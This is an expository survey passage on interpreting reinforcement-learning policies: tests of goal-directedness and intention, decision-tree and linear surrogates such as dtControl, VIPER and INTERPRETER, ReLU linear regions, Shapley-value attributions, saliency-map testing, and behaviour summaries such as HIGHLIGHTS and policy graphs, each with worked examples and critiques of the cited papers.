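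In larger worlds there are too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the agent in its current state, as in the bottom row of the table. The classifiers' success depended on the structure of the environment. When each action led to a random mixture of next states, optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones and were much harder to recognise.

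Xu and Rivera also trained 100 Q-tables for the simulated taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states. Half of the tables had random rewards in every state, and half had sizeable rewards in only 1 per cent of states, which should favour policies that plan for distant rewards. The classifiers could tell these two groups apart, but tests on other policies were inconclusive. The classifiers grouped policies trained to deliver passengers with those that had rewards everywhere, although the delivery reward is fairly sparse. When Xu and Rivera randomly replaced about half of the moves that left the taxi where it was in trained policies, the classifiers put the altered policies in that group even more firmly. This suggests that the classifiers relied on how often the taxi stays still, which is at best a rough sign of having a goal.

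To use this measure, an investigator needs to know how the environment works and choose a distribution of rewards. No distribution is neutral. For example, one that favoured rewards for resting would make "always relax" look more goal-directed than "always party".

### Can an agent intend something without planning?

All four proposals concern what an agent does and leave open how it chooses. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that how it chooses matters. On the traditional view, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it, an intention is a state of the world that the agent is working towards as part of a plan. Researchers call Q-learning model-free because the agent has no model of the world to plan with. Cano Córdoba and colleagues still apply the word "intention" to learnt policies, arguing that reinforcement learning involves implicit planning.

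Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that planning isn't necessary for intention. They compare a model-free agent to fast, habitual human thinking, often called System 1. People often act intentionally without deliberating first. They also cite the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends X by an action if they want X, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for X could stand in for wanting it. If training makes an action more likely because it tends to produce X, this could stand in for the belief and for acting on it.

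Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, because the agent can't predict what its action will cause. The comparison with habit has a similar weakness. The philosophical account they rely on treats a habitual action as intentional because the person once had a relevant conscious intention, perhaps long before. A Q-learning agent has no such earlier moment, unless its training counts as one.

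Their alternative is a test based on failure. According to Duff, a person intends an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it, and Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent's value estimates could show something like disappointment. We can apply this test to the original Q-table for the healthy-or-sick agent, where the entry for relaxing when sick is 1.49. If the agent relaxes and stays sick, the estimate falls by 0.30 to 0.8 × 1.49 = 1.19. If it recovers, the estimate rises by 3.14 to 0.8 × 5.79 = 4.63. Staying sick is therefore a disappointment in this limited sense, so recovery passes the test.

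However, the update formula would produce the same drop if the agent recovered but the Q-table's row for the healthy state happened to contain low values, so the test detects a shortfall in expected reward rather than the absence of health. The test also needs the Q-table, because a frozen policy doesn't compare what happened with any estimate.

Ashton and Franklin suggest in the end that a model-free agent may count as intentional only together with the environment that trained it. Someone who denies that a printed table of actions has intentions can still accept that the table has its present form because relaxing was followed by recovery during training. The two sides then disagree only about whether that history should be called "intention".

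Describing an agent's behaviour as intentional has legal consequences. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business, and Ashton and Franklin warn that such laws would be unenforceable against algorithms if nobody were willing to identify intent in them. This is a good reason to agree on a definition of intent, but it isn't evidence that any particular agent meets one. In the dispute over whether pricing agents punish each other, a court that defined intent by an agent's training history would need the training records. If the court instead asked whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed, it would need access to the agent and probably the means to retrain it.

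## Can a small model replace the table?

The people who use or regulate an agent need a short, accurate account of what it does, even when nobody can establish its goal. In a decision table, a person chooses the cut points between bands. An algorithm can instead put them where the policy's action changes, which usually produces a decision tree. Some trees reproduce the policy exactly, while surrogates imitate it with some errors.

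### Exact compression

*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that turns a controller's lookup table into a decision tree. The tool compares yes-or-no questions, such as "is the temperature at most 19 degrees?", and picks the one that splits the states into the two groups with the least mixed actions. It measures mixture by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each action in a group. Entropy is 0 when every state in the group has the same action. The tool keeps splitting until every group reaches 0, so the finished tree gives the table's action for every state. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, groups states as a band does, but opposite actions can't cancel in a leaf because all its states have the same action.

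Ashok and colleagues tested the tool on ten controllers. Other software had calculated these to meet a requirement, such as keeping a room within a temperature range, and none came from reinforcement learning. For the eight controllers whose tables allow several actions in some states, the tool can also build a smaller tree that keeps only one allowed action per state.

| Controller | States | Leaves, exact tree | Leaves, one action kept |
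|---|---|---|---|
| pole on a cart | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| heating, two variables | 40,311 | 14 | 5 |
| helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 |
| cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| voltage converter | 593,089 | 136 | 5 |
| heating, ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| truck and trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| vehicle | 48,018 | 6,619 | already one action |
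| aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | already one action |

A tree has one fewer question than it has leaves, so the trees for five of the controllers have between one and five questions. The tree for ten-room heating has three questions. It turns the first heater on when room 2 is at or below 20.625 degrees and the second on when room 5 is at or below the same temperature, which amounts to two ordinary thermostats. Ashok and colleagues point out that the building therefore needs two temperature sensors instead of ten.

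Much of this simplicity depends on which actions are kept. When Ashok and colleagues chose one action per state in advance, by a fixed rule, the ten-room tree had 2,704 leaves. It had only four when the tool chose the actions while building the tree, each time favouring the action allowed in the most states in the group. The small tree shows that two sensors are enough for a safe controller, but the original controller may still have used readings from the other eight rooms.

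A frozen greedy policy has one action per state, so it offers no such choice. The vehicle and the aircraft are the closest comparisons, and even with more flexible questions, their smallest trees had 4,886 and 407,523 leaves. An investigator could introduce some choice by letting the tree use any action in untrained cells, or any action whose Q-value is almost the largest. The tree would then describe what the agent learned, but not everything the frozen agent would do. Exact trees are unlikely to help much with the pricing agents, because a table in which neighbouring cells rarely match needs almost one leaf per cell.

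### Questions that use expert knowledge

In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) show how dropping allowed actions can make a controller worse. The cruise controller has to avoid hitting the car in front and should preferably stay close to it. Its lookup table is 418 megabytes. The standard exact tree has 987 nodes (questions and leaves together), and the one-action tree has three. But the three-node tree only ever slows the car to its minimum speed, which is safe but does nothing to keep it close to the car in front. Allowing questions based on the equations of motion produced an 11-node tree that keeps every allowed action.

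In their 2020 paper, Ashok and colleagues saw from a small cruise-control tree that the car slowed down when the one in front was far away, and they traced this to a bug in the model. But a one-action tree might also slow the car only because slowing down was allowed in so many states, so an investigator should check the full table before blaming the model.

Version 2.0 lets users suggest formulas for the questions. For example, a user can enter the template d + (v₁ − v₂)·c₀ > c₁, where d is the gap between two cars, v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The tool then looks for suitable values of c₀ and c₁. With c₀ = −3, the left-hand side is the gap in three seconds' time if neither car changes speed.

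The new version can also split on variables with no natural order, such as colours, so the questions no longer depend on arbitrary number codes. Users can choose questions by hand in a graphical interface and import controllers from two programs that analyse systems involving chance.

The other main change is a better way to choose which actions to keep. Suppose six states form two columns of three. Every state on the left allows action a, every state on the right allows b, and the upper two in each column also allow c. The old method favours c, the most common action, and needs two splits. The new method considers which actions the states on each side of a split share, so it needs only one split, between left and right. Across seven controllers, the new method made five trees smaller and left two unchanged. The helicopter's tree fell from 221 nodes to 123, but the truck's still had 31,499.

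### VIPER, step by step

An exact tree needs a finite list of states, so for a neural network that receives continuous measurements, researchers usually fit a surrogate to a sample of its decisions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the agent's states and actions and fits a tree to them. But the tree's mistakes can lead it into states the agent never reached, for which it had no training examples.

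VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, collects examples where the tree itself goes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Run the trained agent and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up the agent's action in each recorded state, and give the state a weight.
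3. Fit a tree to all the examples collected so far, counting each according to its weight.
4. Run the new tree, record the states it reaches, and return to step 2.

The weight measures how much a wrong action could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state under the agent's policy, which for a greedy agent is the largest Q-value in the row. The smallest Q-value belongs to the worst available action. Here are state A of the warehouse robot and a new state, D, where the choice hardly matters:

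| State | North | East | South | West | Agent's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | east | 3.2 |
| D | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 | north | 0.2 |

Suppose the tree has reached its size limit and one leaf contains one state like A and ten like D. Without weights, the leaf chooses north, by ten examples to one. With VIPER's weights, it chooses east, by 3.2 to 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. This cuts fidelity in the leaf from 91 per cent to 9 per cent but loses less return. Going east in all ten D states loses only 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, whereas going north in A would lose 2.7.

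The formula only roughly estimates these losses, because it assumes the worst action rather than the one the tree would take. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) presents VIPER with a penalty equal to the actual loss, which gives the 2.7 and 1.0 above. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) replaces V(s) with the average Q-value. The weights are then 1.03 and 0.10, and east only just wins.

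The weights may matter less than the choice of states. Kohler and colleagues (2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size performed about equally well on average. This contradicts Bastani and colleagues' claim that weighting gives smaller trees, though the 2024 trees also allowed more flexible questions. In the 2025 comparison, methods that used states the tree itself reached clearly outperformed behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

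### Programs and formulas

The 2024 paper also introduces INTERPRETER, a tool that fits a tree and prints it as a short Python program of if-else statements, which people can edit directly. The conditions can use the difference between two variables, such as the heights of a bat and a ball. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the agent earned points for destroying enemies and none for each diver it saved, so the program did not bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

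A policy can also be a formula found by automatic search. Mikel Landajuela and colleagues published one such method in 2021, which Kohler and colleagues list among those tested only on toy problems. Another method searches among polynomial equations and has a language model explain the result. Kohler and colleagues suspect that these explanations reflect the language model's prior knowledge of the task more than the equation, a known problem with explanations written by language models.

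### Linear rules

The simplest formulas are weighted sums. In their 2025 paper, Kohler and colleagues print a complete linear policy for the hill-climbing task MountainCar. With position p and velocity v, it calculates three scores and takes the action with the largest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5, the policy pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009, and pushes right if the car is standing still or moving slowly to the right. It mostly pushes the way the car is already going, a pattern that is easier to describe in words than to see in nine decimal numbers.

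One set of weights is often too simple for a whole policy. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear rule in each. The regions are Voronoi cells: each has a central point, and a state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest. The method adds new centres where the agent's own value estimates suggest that the current rule performs badly.

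For a version of MountainCar with a continuous force, one run produced three rules:

| Centre (position, velocity) | Force |
|---|---|
| (−0.880, 0.002) | −8.972p + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| (−0.573, 0.000) | −1.846p + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| (−0.175, 0.044) | 1.000 |

When the car is at rest at −0.5, the middle rule gives a force of −0.64, which pushes it left, up the nearer slope. Further up, the first rule changes the force from negative to positive. When the car comes back through −0.5 at a velocity of 0.03, the middle rule gives a force of +0.55, which speeds it up. On the final climb, the last rule gives a constant force of 1 to the right.

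The three regions are nearly parallel stripes, ordered by position. Positions in this task differ by up to 1.8 and velocities by at most 0.14, so position dominates the calculation of the nearest centre. Measuring velocity in different units would tilt the stripes even if the agent stayed the same, so their direction is not evidence that the agent's behaviour changes mainly with position.

### The linear regions of a small network

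Some neural networks already consist of linear rules, so an investigator can list the rules without fitting a surrogate. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. The heater whose power falls steadily from full at 18 degrees to zero at 20 needs only two such units:

power = 0.5 × max(0, 20 − T) − 0.5 × max(0, 18 − T)

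Below 18 degrees, both units are active and the power is 1. Between 18 and 20, only the first is active and the power is 10 − 0.5T. Above 20, neither is active and the power is 0. Each combination of active units gives one linear region of the policy. The edges of these regions are exact, so nobody has to choose temperature bands.

*Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Cohan, 2021) maps the regions for an agent that starts at rest and has to reach a point 100 units away. Its network receives the agent's position and velocity and has two layers of four units, which allow at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations. After a short period of training, only 14 regions appeared in the part of the state space that Cohan examined, so 14 short formulas describe the whole network there. The agent's path crossed nine of these regions.

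Cohan found that in larger networks, training made the regions finer near the goal and along the agent's path. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also focuses on how densely the regions lie along a policy's own trajectories. Counting regions can overstate a policy's complexity, because neighbouring regions may have almost identical formulas. Cohan also suggests that the share of regions an agent visits could indicate how "smart" its policy is. But that share rose in deeper networks partly because they had fewer regions in total, so it is doubtful evidence of intelligence.

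### How small is readable?

A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 questions, but a single decision involves only six. Kohler and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both running time, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and memory, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. They fitted roughly 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear rules and small networks, and rewrote them as plain sequences of elementary steps. Without this rewriting, policies of very different sizes got almost the same scores.

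Trees ran faster than networks, but a compact network could use less memory than a tree. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network had the best balance of return and readability in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, and a tree had the best balance in the video game Pong. None of the surrogates solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 variables.

These measures are easy to compute and repeatable, and Kohler and colleagues show that they lead to some of the same conclusions as earlier studies of human readers. But a computer multiplies a velocity by 30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while a person finds the multiplication harder. Running time also doesn't reflect whether the variables' names mean something to the reader.

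In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with large trees and shrink them. Their most successful method counts how often each part of the tree is used, removes the least-used parts, and accepts the change only if the return stays above a limit. On CartPole, another pole-balancing task, one such step cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss. On a continuous version of LunarLander, the average return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. The standard deviations were above 90, so the higher return with 32 leaves than with 126 may be due to chance.

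Pruning the tree by how often each branch is used removes the branches for rare states first. Checking the pruned tree's return protects a rare but important branch only if enough test runs reach it. A pruned tree could therefore earn a high return in testing even though it has lost the agent's response to emergencies.

### Equal scores do not mean equal actions

Papers on surrogates often report how well the surrogate performs, and the results vary widely between tasks.

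| Task | Surrogate | Agent's return | Surrogate's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | tree, up to 1,024 leaves (Ringer and Tokic) | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| MountainCar, continuous | about 6 linear rules (Deproost and colleagues) | 93.7 | 90.8 |
| BipedalWalker, another walking robot | about 117 linear rules | 313 | 226 |
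| pole on a cart | tree, up to 7 questions per decision (Al-Tamari and Kadour) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 117 rules for BipedalWalker do not make a short explanation. With 24 state variables and four actions, the rules and their centres contain more than 14,000 numbers.

None of the figures in the table measures fidelity. On LunarLander the tree scored 84 points more than the agent it imitates, so the two can't have behaved alike throughout. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the agent was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. If so, the tree is a better controller, but we can learn little from it about why the agent scored only 149.

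The pole-balancing agents show that policies with identical returns can behave differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour's neural network applies smooth, varying forces and keeps the pole almost vertical. Their tree switches rapidly between pushing one way and the other, and the pole swings between two angles. Both earn the maximum return because the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. Al-Tamari and Kadour acknowledge that the tree's constant switching could cause severe wear on a real machine.

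They plot the tree's forces against the network's and describe the agreement as strong, but give no figure. Their account of the tree's stability is also unreliable. They report swings of about 0.5 radians either side of vertical, but a run ends when the pole passes 0.2095 radians, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. They also say that the result "mathematically proves" stability, but 50 successful runs are only evidence of it.

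High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good return either. If a surrogate has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing with its agent at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 0.004 per cent chance of agreeing at all 1,000 steps of an episode that long. Whether the disagreements lower the return depends on where they occur, and VIPER's weights are meant to shift them to states where they do the least harm.

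### Fidelity depends on the states sampled

The battery agent responds only to price. A surrogate that uses only the charge, buying when the charge is high and otherwise selling, still matches the agent in 66 per cent of the 1,000 recorded steps. The matches comprise 240 steps at low charge, 180 at middle charge and 240 at high charge. If charge and price were unrelated and both prices equally common, the surrogate's fidelity would be 50 per cent.

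A fidelity figure needs a description of the states it was measured on. Al-Tamari and Kadour collected theirs by running the neural network with random noise added to its actions, so that the states would include recoveries from near-failures. This is a sensible way to find useful examples, but the tree swings the pole in its own pattern and may spend most of its time in other states. Measuring agreement on the tree's own runs as well would show whether it also matches the network there.

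### What a split on a variable shows

A surrogate can match the policy's action in every recorded state and still use the wrong variables. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues fitted a program to a human rule for fertilising maize, which they describe as applying 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program matched every action, but it tests nitrogen, grain weight, biomass and the plant's growth stage as well as the number of days.

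The crop grows as the days pass, so its measurements can substitute for the date. An agricultural expert confirmed that the variables the program relies on make agronomic sense. But the human rule follows fixed dates and doesn't measure biomass, so the program might depart from it in a season with unusually slow growth.

The same problem arises in Pong, where the opponent's bat follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.9 per cent. One of the six questions in Kohler and colleagues' program used the height of the opponent's bat. When they replaced that height with the ball's, the program played the ordinary game equally well. Ordinary play therefore provides almost no evidence about which of the two heights the original network used. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after each return, the unedited program did much worse and the edited one didn't.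 This test shows what the program depends on, but an investigator would have to run the network against the same opponent to find out what the network depends on.

### The cart-pole map

To explain their pole-balancing tree, Al-Tamari and Kadour draw a map of its actions at different pole angles and angular velocities, with the cart's position and velocity both held at zero. They write that it "proves the tree prioritizes angular velocity" and uses a variable they call pole urgency to create diagonal boundaries. Pole urgency is

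u = θ + Kω

where θ is the pole's angle, ω is its angular velocity and K is a constant they chose. They calculated this quantity in advance and supplied it to the tree as an extra input.

The map holds two variables fixed, so it can't show how angular velocity compares with them. It also can't show whether angle or angular velocity matters more, because that depends on how much each typically varies. Suppose K is 0.2 and the tree reverses its push when u crosses zero. If the angle typically varies by 0.05 radians and the angular velocity by 0.5 radians per second, they contribute 0.05 and 0.10 to u, so angular velocity matters more. If the angular velocity varies by only 0.1 radians per second, the boundary on the map is the same, but angular velocity contributes only 0.02 and the angle matters more.

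The diagonal boundaries are good evidence that the tree uses pole urgency, although the tree's printed questions would show this more directly. Because the designers put the formula into the tree, the boundaries aren't evidence that the neural network learned such a rule. The researchers could have drawn the same map for the network and compared the two.

### Policies that are readable from the start

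These doubts about surrogates don't apply if the readable model is itself the agent. Researchers can train a tree or a linear rule directly, instead of training it to imitate a network. Al-Tamari and Kadour cite Decision Tree Policy Optimization, a 2024 method by Vos and Verwer, as showing that trees can match the performance of neural networks. Kohler and colleagues (2025) mention linear policies, found by random search, that can control simulated robots.

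In a policy of this kind, the printed questions determine the agent's actions, so there is no need to measure how faithfully the tree matches the agent. If a Pong agent's tree tests the height of the opponent's bat, the agent depends on that height in the states that reach the question. The tree can still contain untrained branches, and a readable rule is no better evidence of purpose than any other rule.

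Whether a small readable policy can perform well enough depends on the task. INTERPRETER's trees of up to 64 nodes matched or beat the original agents on six of eight Atari games, but could not control the Walker2d robot properly. Those trees were trained to imitate the original agents, so their failures don't rule out that small trees trained directly on the task could do better.

An organisation with a good surrogate can also replace the original agent with it. The surrogate's return and safety then matter more than its fidelity, so LunarLander's higher-scoring tree counts as an improvement even though it copies the agent badly. If the original agent stays in use, the tree is only a hypothesis about how that agent makes decisions.

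## What do feature attributions, sample episodes and altered states add?

An investigator can also explain the agent without fitting a substitute model. Feature attributions divide the credit for an action among the state variables. Summaries select or condense stretches of the agent's behaviour. The investigator can also alter states to look for changes that would have led to a different action. Researchers developed many of these methods for large neural networks, and some add little when the whole policy fits on a page.

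### Shapley values for two variables

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a group. A member's Shapley value is the change in the payoff when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. In a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, each party's Shapley value for passing a vote is one third, because any two of them make a majority.

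For a policy, the members are the state variables and the payoff is the action, or the probability of one particular action. With two variables there are only two orders. Write v₀ for the mean action when we know neither variable, v(1) and v(2) for the mean when we know one of them, and v(1, 2) for the action when we know both. The first variable's Shapley value is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v₀] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

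and the formula for φ₂ swaps the two variables. The two values add up to v(1, 2) − v₀, the difference between the agent's action in this state and its average action.

To use the formula, we have to define the mean action when a variable is unknown. A conditional calculation averages over the recorded steps that match the known variables, as a visited average does. A marginal calculation keeps the known variables fixed and takes the unknown ones from the whole record, as partial dependence does. Here are both calculations for the battery agent when its charge is low and the price is high, a state in which it sells (−1).

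| Known variables | Conditional mean | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| charge | −0.5 | 0 |
| price | −1 | −1 |
| both | −1 | −1 |
| **Shapley value of charge** | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of price** | −0.75 | −1 |

The agent ignores its charge, but the conditional calculation gives charge a quarter of the credit because a low charge makes a high price more likely.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* mainly uses the conditional version. In its running example, a self-driving vehicle follows the arrows on road signs that also show the distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction has a right arrow and "10 miles", and the one at the second has a left arrow and "2 miles". The vehicle doesn't use the distance, but the arrow and the distance each get an attribution of 0.25 for the right turn, because either is enough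 to tell the two signs apart.

The paper defends this choice by arguing that a marginal calculation would query the policy about signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with "2 miles", and that most neural networks use every input to some degree anyway. The argument about networks is weak for a lookup table, which can ignore a variable completely. But the argument about missing signs applies to tables too, because an invented combination may correspond to a cell that training never reached. An investigator who has the policy can calculate both versions, and a large difference between them suggests that the variables are correlated.

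Shapley values can pick up the effect of an interaction that one-variable tables miss, but they don't always distinguish it from separate effects. When both pressure sensors read high, the valve agent opens the valve (+1). Knowing one reading leaves the mean action at 0 and knowing both raises it to 1, so each sensor gets 0.5. An agent that added half a unit for each high reading and subtracted half for each low one would get the same two values in this state, although its sensors don't interact. The two-way table of four cells distinguishes these agents.

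The conditional values always average to zero over all visited states, so their average doesn't summarise the policy. For the battery agent, charge has a value of −0.25 in 320 steps, +0.25 in another 320 and 0 in the rest. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.16 for charge and 0.92 for price, but these figures don't show the direction of the effect.

### Actions, outcomes and forecasts

An attribution can explain the agent's action, the return that follows or somebody's forecast of that return, and these three attributions can differ completely. In the road-sign example, the vehicle loses 1 point per action and earns 10 for arriving. The left and right routes from the first junction are equally long, so the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns. The arrow therefore gets credit for the turn but not for the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn leaves the map, so the return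 is 9 if the vehicle follows the sign and averages 4 if it turns at random. If the vehicle uses only the arrow, the arrow gets credit for the whole 5-point difference.

An observer who knows only that the vehicle is at one of the two junctions forecasts a return of 8.5. When she reads the first sign, she lowers the forecast to 8, and arrow and distance each get an attribution of −0.25. Her forecast has no effect on the vehicle.

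The paper's clearest example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. If the agent also plays perfectly, every position leads to a draw, so no square helps to forecast the result and all nine get a Shapley value of zero. When Shapley values are used to explain the outcome instead of the forecast, the highest values go to the opponent's two marks in a line that the agent must block. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates. Their results explain forecasts, so it is a mistake to read them as reasons for the agent's actions.

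The paper also warns that Shapley values reveal neither causes nor the agent's internal reasoning. A wrong reading of them can easily sound right. In a 2023 paper, the same researchers accidentally swapped the values for a taxi's two coordinates, and they later judged their discussion of them "not entirely incorrect".

For an agent with six variables, an exact calculation needs only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of known variables per state, so finding inputs worth examining this way takes little computation. The attributions can't show which of several possible purposes the agent has, because they depend only on the policy. For example, the attributions for the party-and-rest agent's actions are the same whether its reward was for partying or for resting.

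### ReShap

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) combine Shapley values with surrogates in *ReShap*. They trained neural-network agents on two Atari games and on LunarLander, using three learning algorithms, and recorded 1,000 episodes for each environment. They calculated Shapley values for the recorded states, then fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to the agents' actions as surrogates. The Shapley values don't affect which states the surrogates learn from, so they don't improve the surrogates.

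In LunarLander, whose eight variables are physical quantities, vertical velocity had the largest average absolute attribution for all three agents, followed by altitude or horizontal position. This is plausible, since a lander that ignored its speed of descent would probably crash. But the ranking doesn't show whether an agent brakes when it falls too fast, and its top variable doesn't distinguish the strongest agent from the two that Qian and colleagues call weaker. It would be more useful to see which actions each agent chooses at several speeds of descent, with the other variables held fixed.

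Qian and colleagues' formula for deterministic policies also averages the action numbers, which are only labels in LunarLander, so an even mixture of doing nothing (0) and firing the main engine (2) would count as firing the left engine (1).

The Atari attributions are harder to use because they refer to 16 unnamed features that a network extracted from the screen. One agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded steps of MsPacman. Its Shapley values were correctly close to zero, but a count of its actions would have been easier to interpret.

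### Saliency maps put to the test

A saliency map is an attribution for an image. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes and colours the patch by the size of the change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated salient areas as the agent's focus, 40 went on to explain its behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

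Atrey and colleagues did not retest these claims, so their work does not show how many would hold up. They wrote three hypotheses of their own that an experiment could contradict, each in the same form: a named object is salient, so the agent has learnt to recognise something, which leads it to behave in a certain way. They then changed the state of the game, rather than the pixels, and drew new saliency maps.

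| Salient object | Hypothesis | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap in the bricks (Breakout) | the agent aims at gaps | move the bricks, then also the ball and paddle | saliency depended on where the gap was |
| displayed score (Amidar) | the agent uses the score to guide its route | reset, randomise, fix or count down the score | rewards changed, but saliency hardly did |
| nearby enemies (Amidar) | the agent recognises close enemies and avoids them | move enemies closer or further away | almost no effect of distance on saliency |

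The score experiment is the most instructive. The agent's results did depend on the displayed number, so the map had highlighted something relevant. But the maps looked much the same when the agent played well and when it died early, so they didn't show which changes would hurt it. The enemy hypothesis came from a pattern the researchers thought they had seen while watching. They measured 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship, even before they moved anything.

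These tests covered two games and one type of network from 2019, so they are poor evidence about later saliency methods. The procedure is still sound, and it is easier to apply to a simple agent. If the agent's state consists of six named variables, a reader can change each one and look up the new action without needing a heat map.

### Selected episodes

Attributions concern one moment at a time. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, instead makes a short video of the agent from moments at which the choice of action matters most. It measures importance by the gap between the best and worst action values:

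importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For a greedy agent, this score equals VIPER's weight, so the warehouse robot's state A, where east is clearly best, scores far higher than state D, where the choice hardly matters. A high score may mean only that one action is bad, since the gap can be large even when all the others are equally good.

Selecting which moments to show changes what a viewer can learn. If the robot spends 10 steps in states like A and 990 in states like D, a summary of the ten most important moments shows it going east every time. The viewer can't tell whether it wavers between actions in the other 990 steps. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which showing critical states increased people's trust in an agent. That trust is justified only if the selected moments fairly represent how the agent behaves in the situations where people will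 rely on it.

The scores also come from the agent's own estimates. In the untrained state C, all four entries are zero, so the gap is zero and the state never appears in the summary. A danger the agent has failed to learn about is missing for the same reason.

Selecting which states to show can make identical behaviour seem to have different purposes. The party-and-rest agent has its larger gap when healthy if it was rewarded for partying, and when sick if it was rewarded for resting. A summary of only the more important state would show one agent partying and the other resting, although both follow the same policy.

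Strategic states are an alternative that doesn't depend on this gap. They are points that many of the agent's routes pass through, such as the only doorway between two rooms. The doorway counts as strategic whether the robot has one sensible move there or several equally good ones. Such states help a viewer follow the agent's routes, but the agent doesn't necessarily aim for a doorway it uses often.

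### Graphs of groups and moves

A graph can summarise behaviour without leaving out the ordinary moments. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build an abstract policy graph, in which each node is a group of states and each arrow has the probability of moving from one group to another. They first sort recorded steps by the agent's action, discarding any in which the current policy would act differently. They then split the groups by yes-or-no features that make a large difference to the state's value:

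importance = |q₁ − q₀| × √(p₀p₁)

Here q₁ and q₀ are the average values of the states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are their shares of the group. Suppose a delivery robot goes east in 100 steps. It carries a box in 50 of them, and the average value is 8 with the box and 4 without it, so the importance of the box is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Its battery is more than half full in 90 of the steps, which have an average value of 6.1, compared with 5.1 for the other 10, so the importance of the battery is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The method therefore splits the group by whether the robot has a box, and keeps splitting until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen limit. The arrows come from counting where the steps in each group led.

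Topin and Veloso use value because states with similar values probably lead to similar futures. This assumption fails, for example, in noughts and crosses between perfect players, where every position has the same value. The method would then split the positions only by the agent's next move.

The graph also assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Suppose the robot pauses at a charger on its way out and on its way back, and the two pauses have the same value. The graph may merge them and give a 50 per cent chance of leaving in each direction, which suggests that the robot often turns round at the charger when it never does.

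CAPS, the method of McCalmone and colleagues, adds descriptions in words. It uses a tree to cluster fewer than 500 recorded steps, each including the agent's action and value estimate. It then chooses a level of the tree by penalising errors in the predicted values, mixed actions within groups and the number of groups. Users supply simple statements such as "moving left slowly", and each group's label combines the ones that are true often enough in it. Some labels exclude very little, such as one for a pole-balancing agent that includes "cart is either moving left or right".

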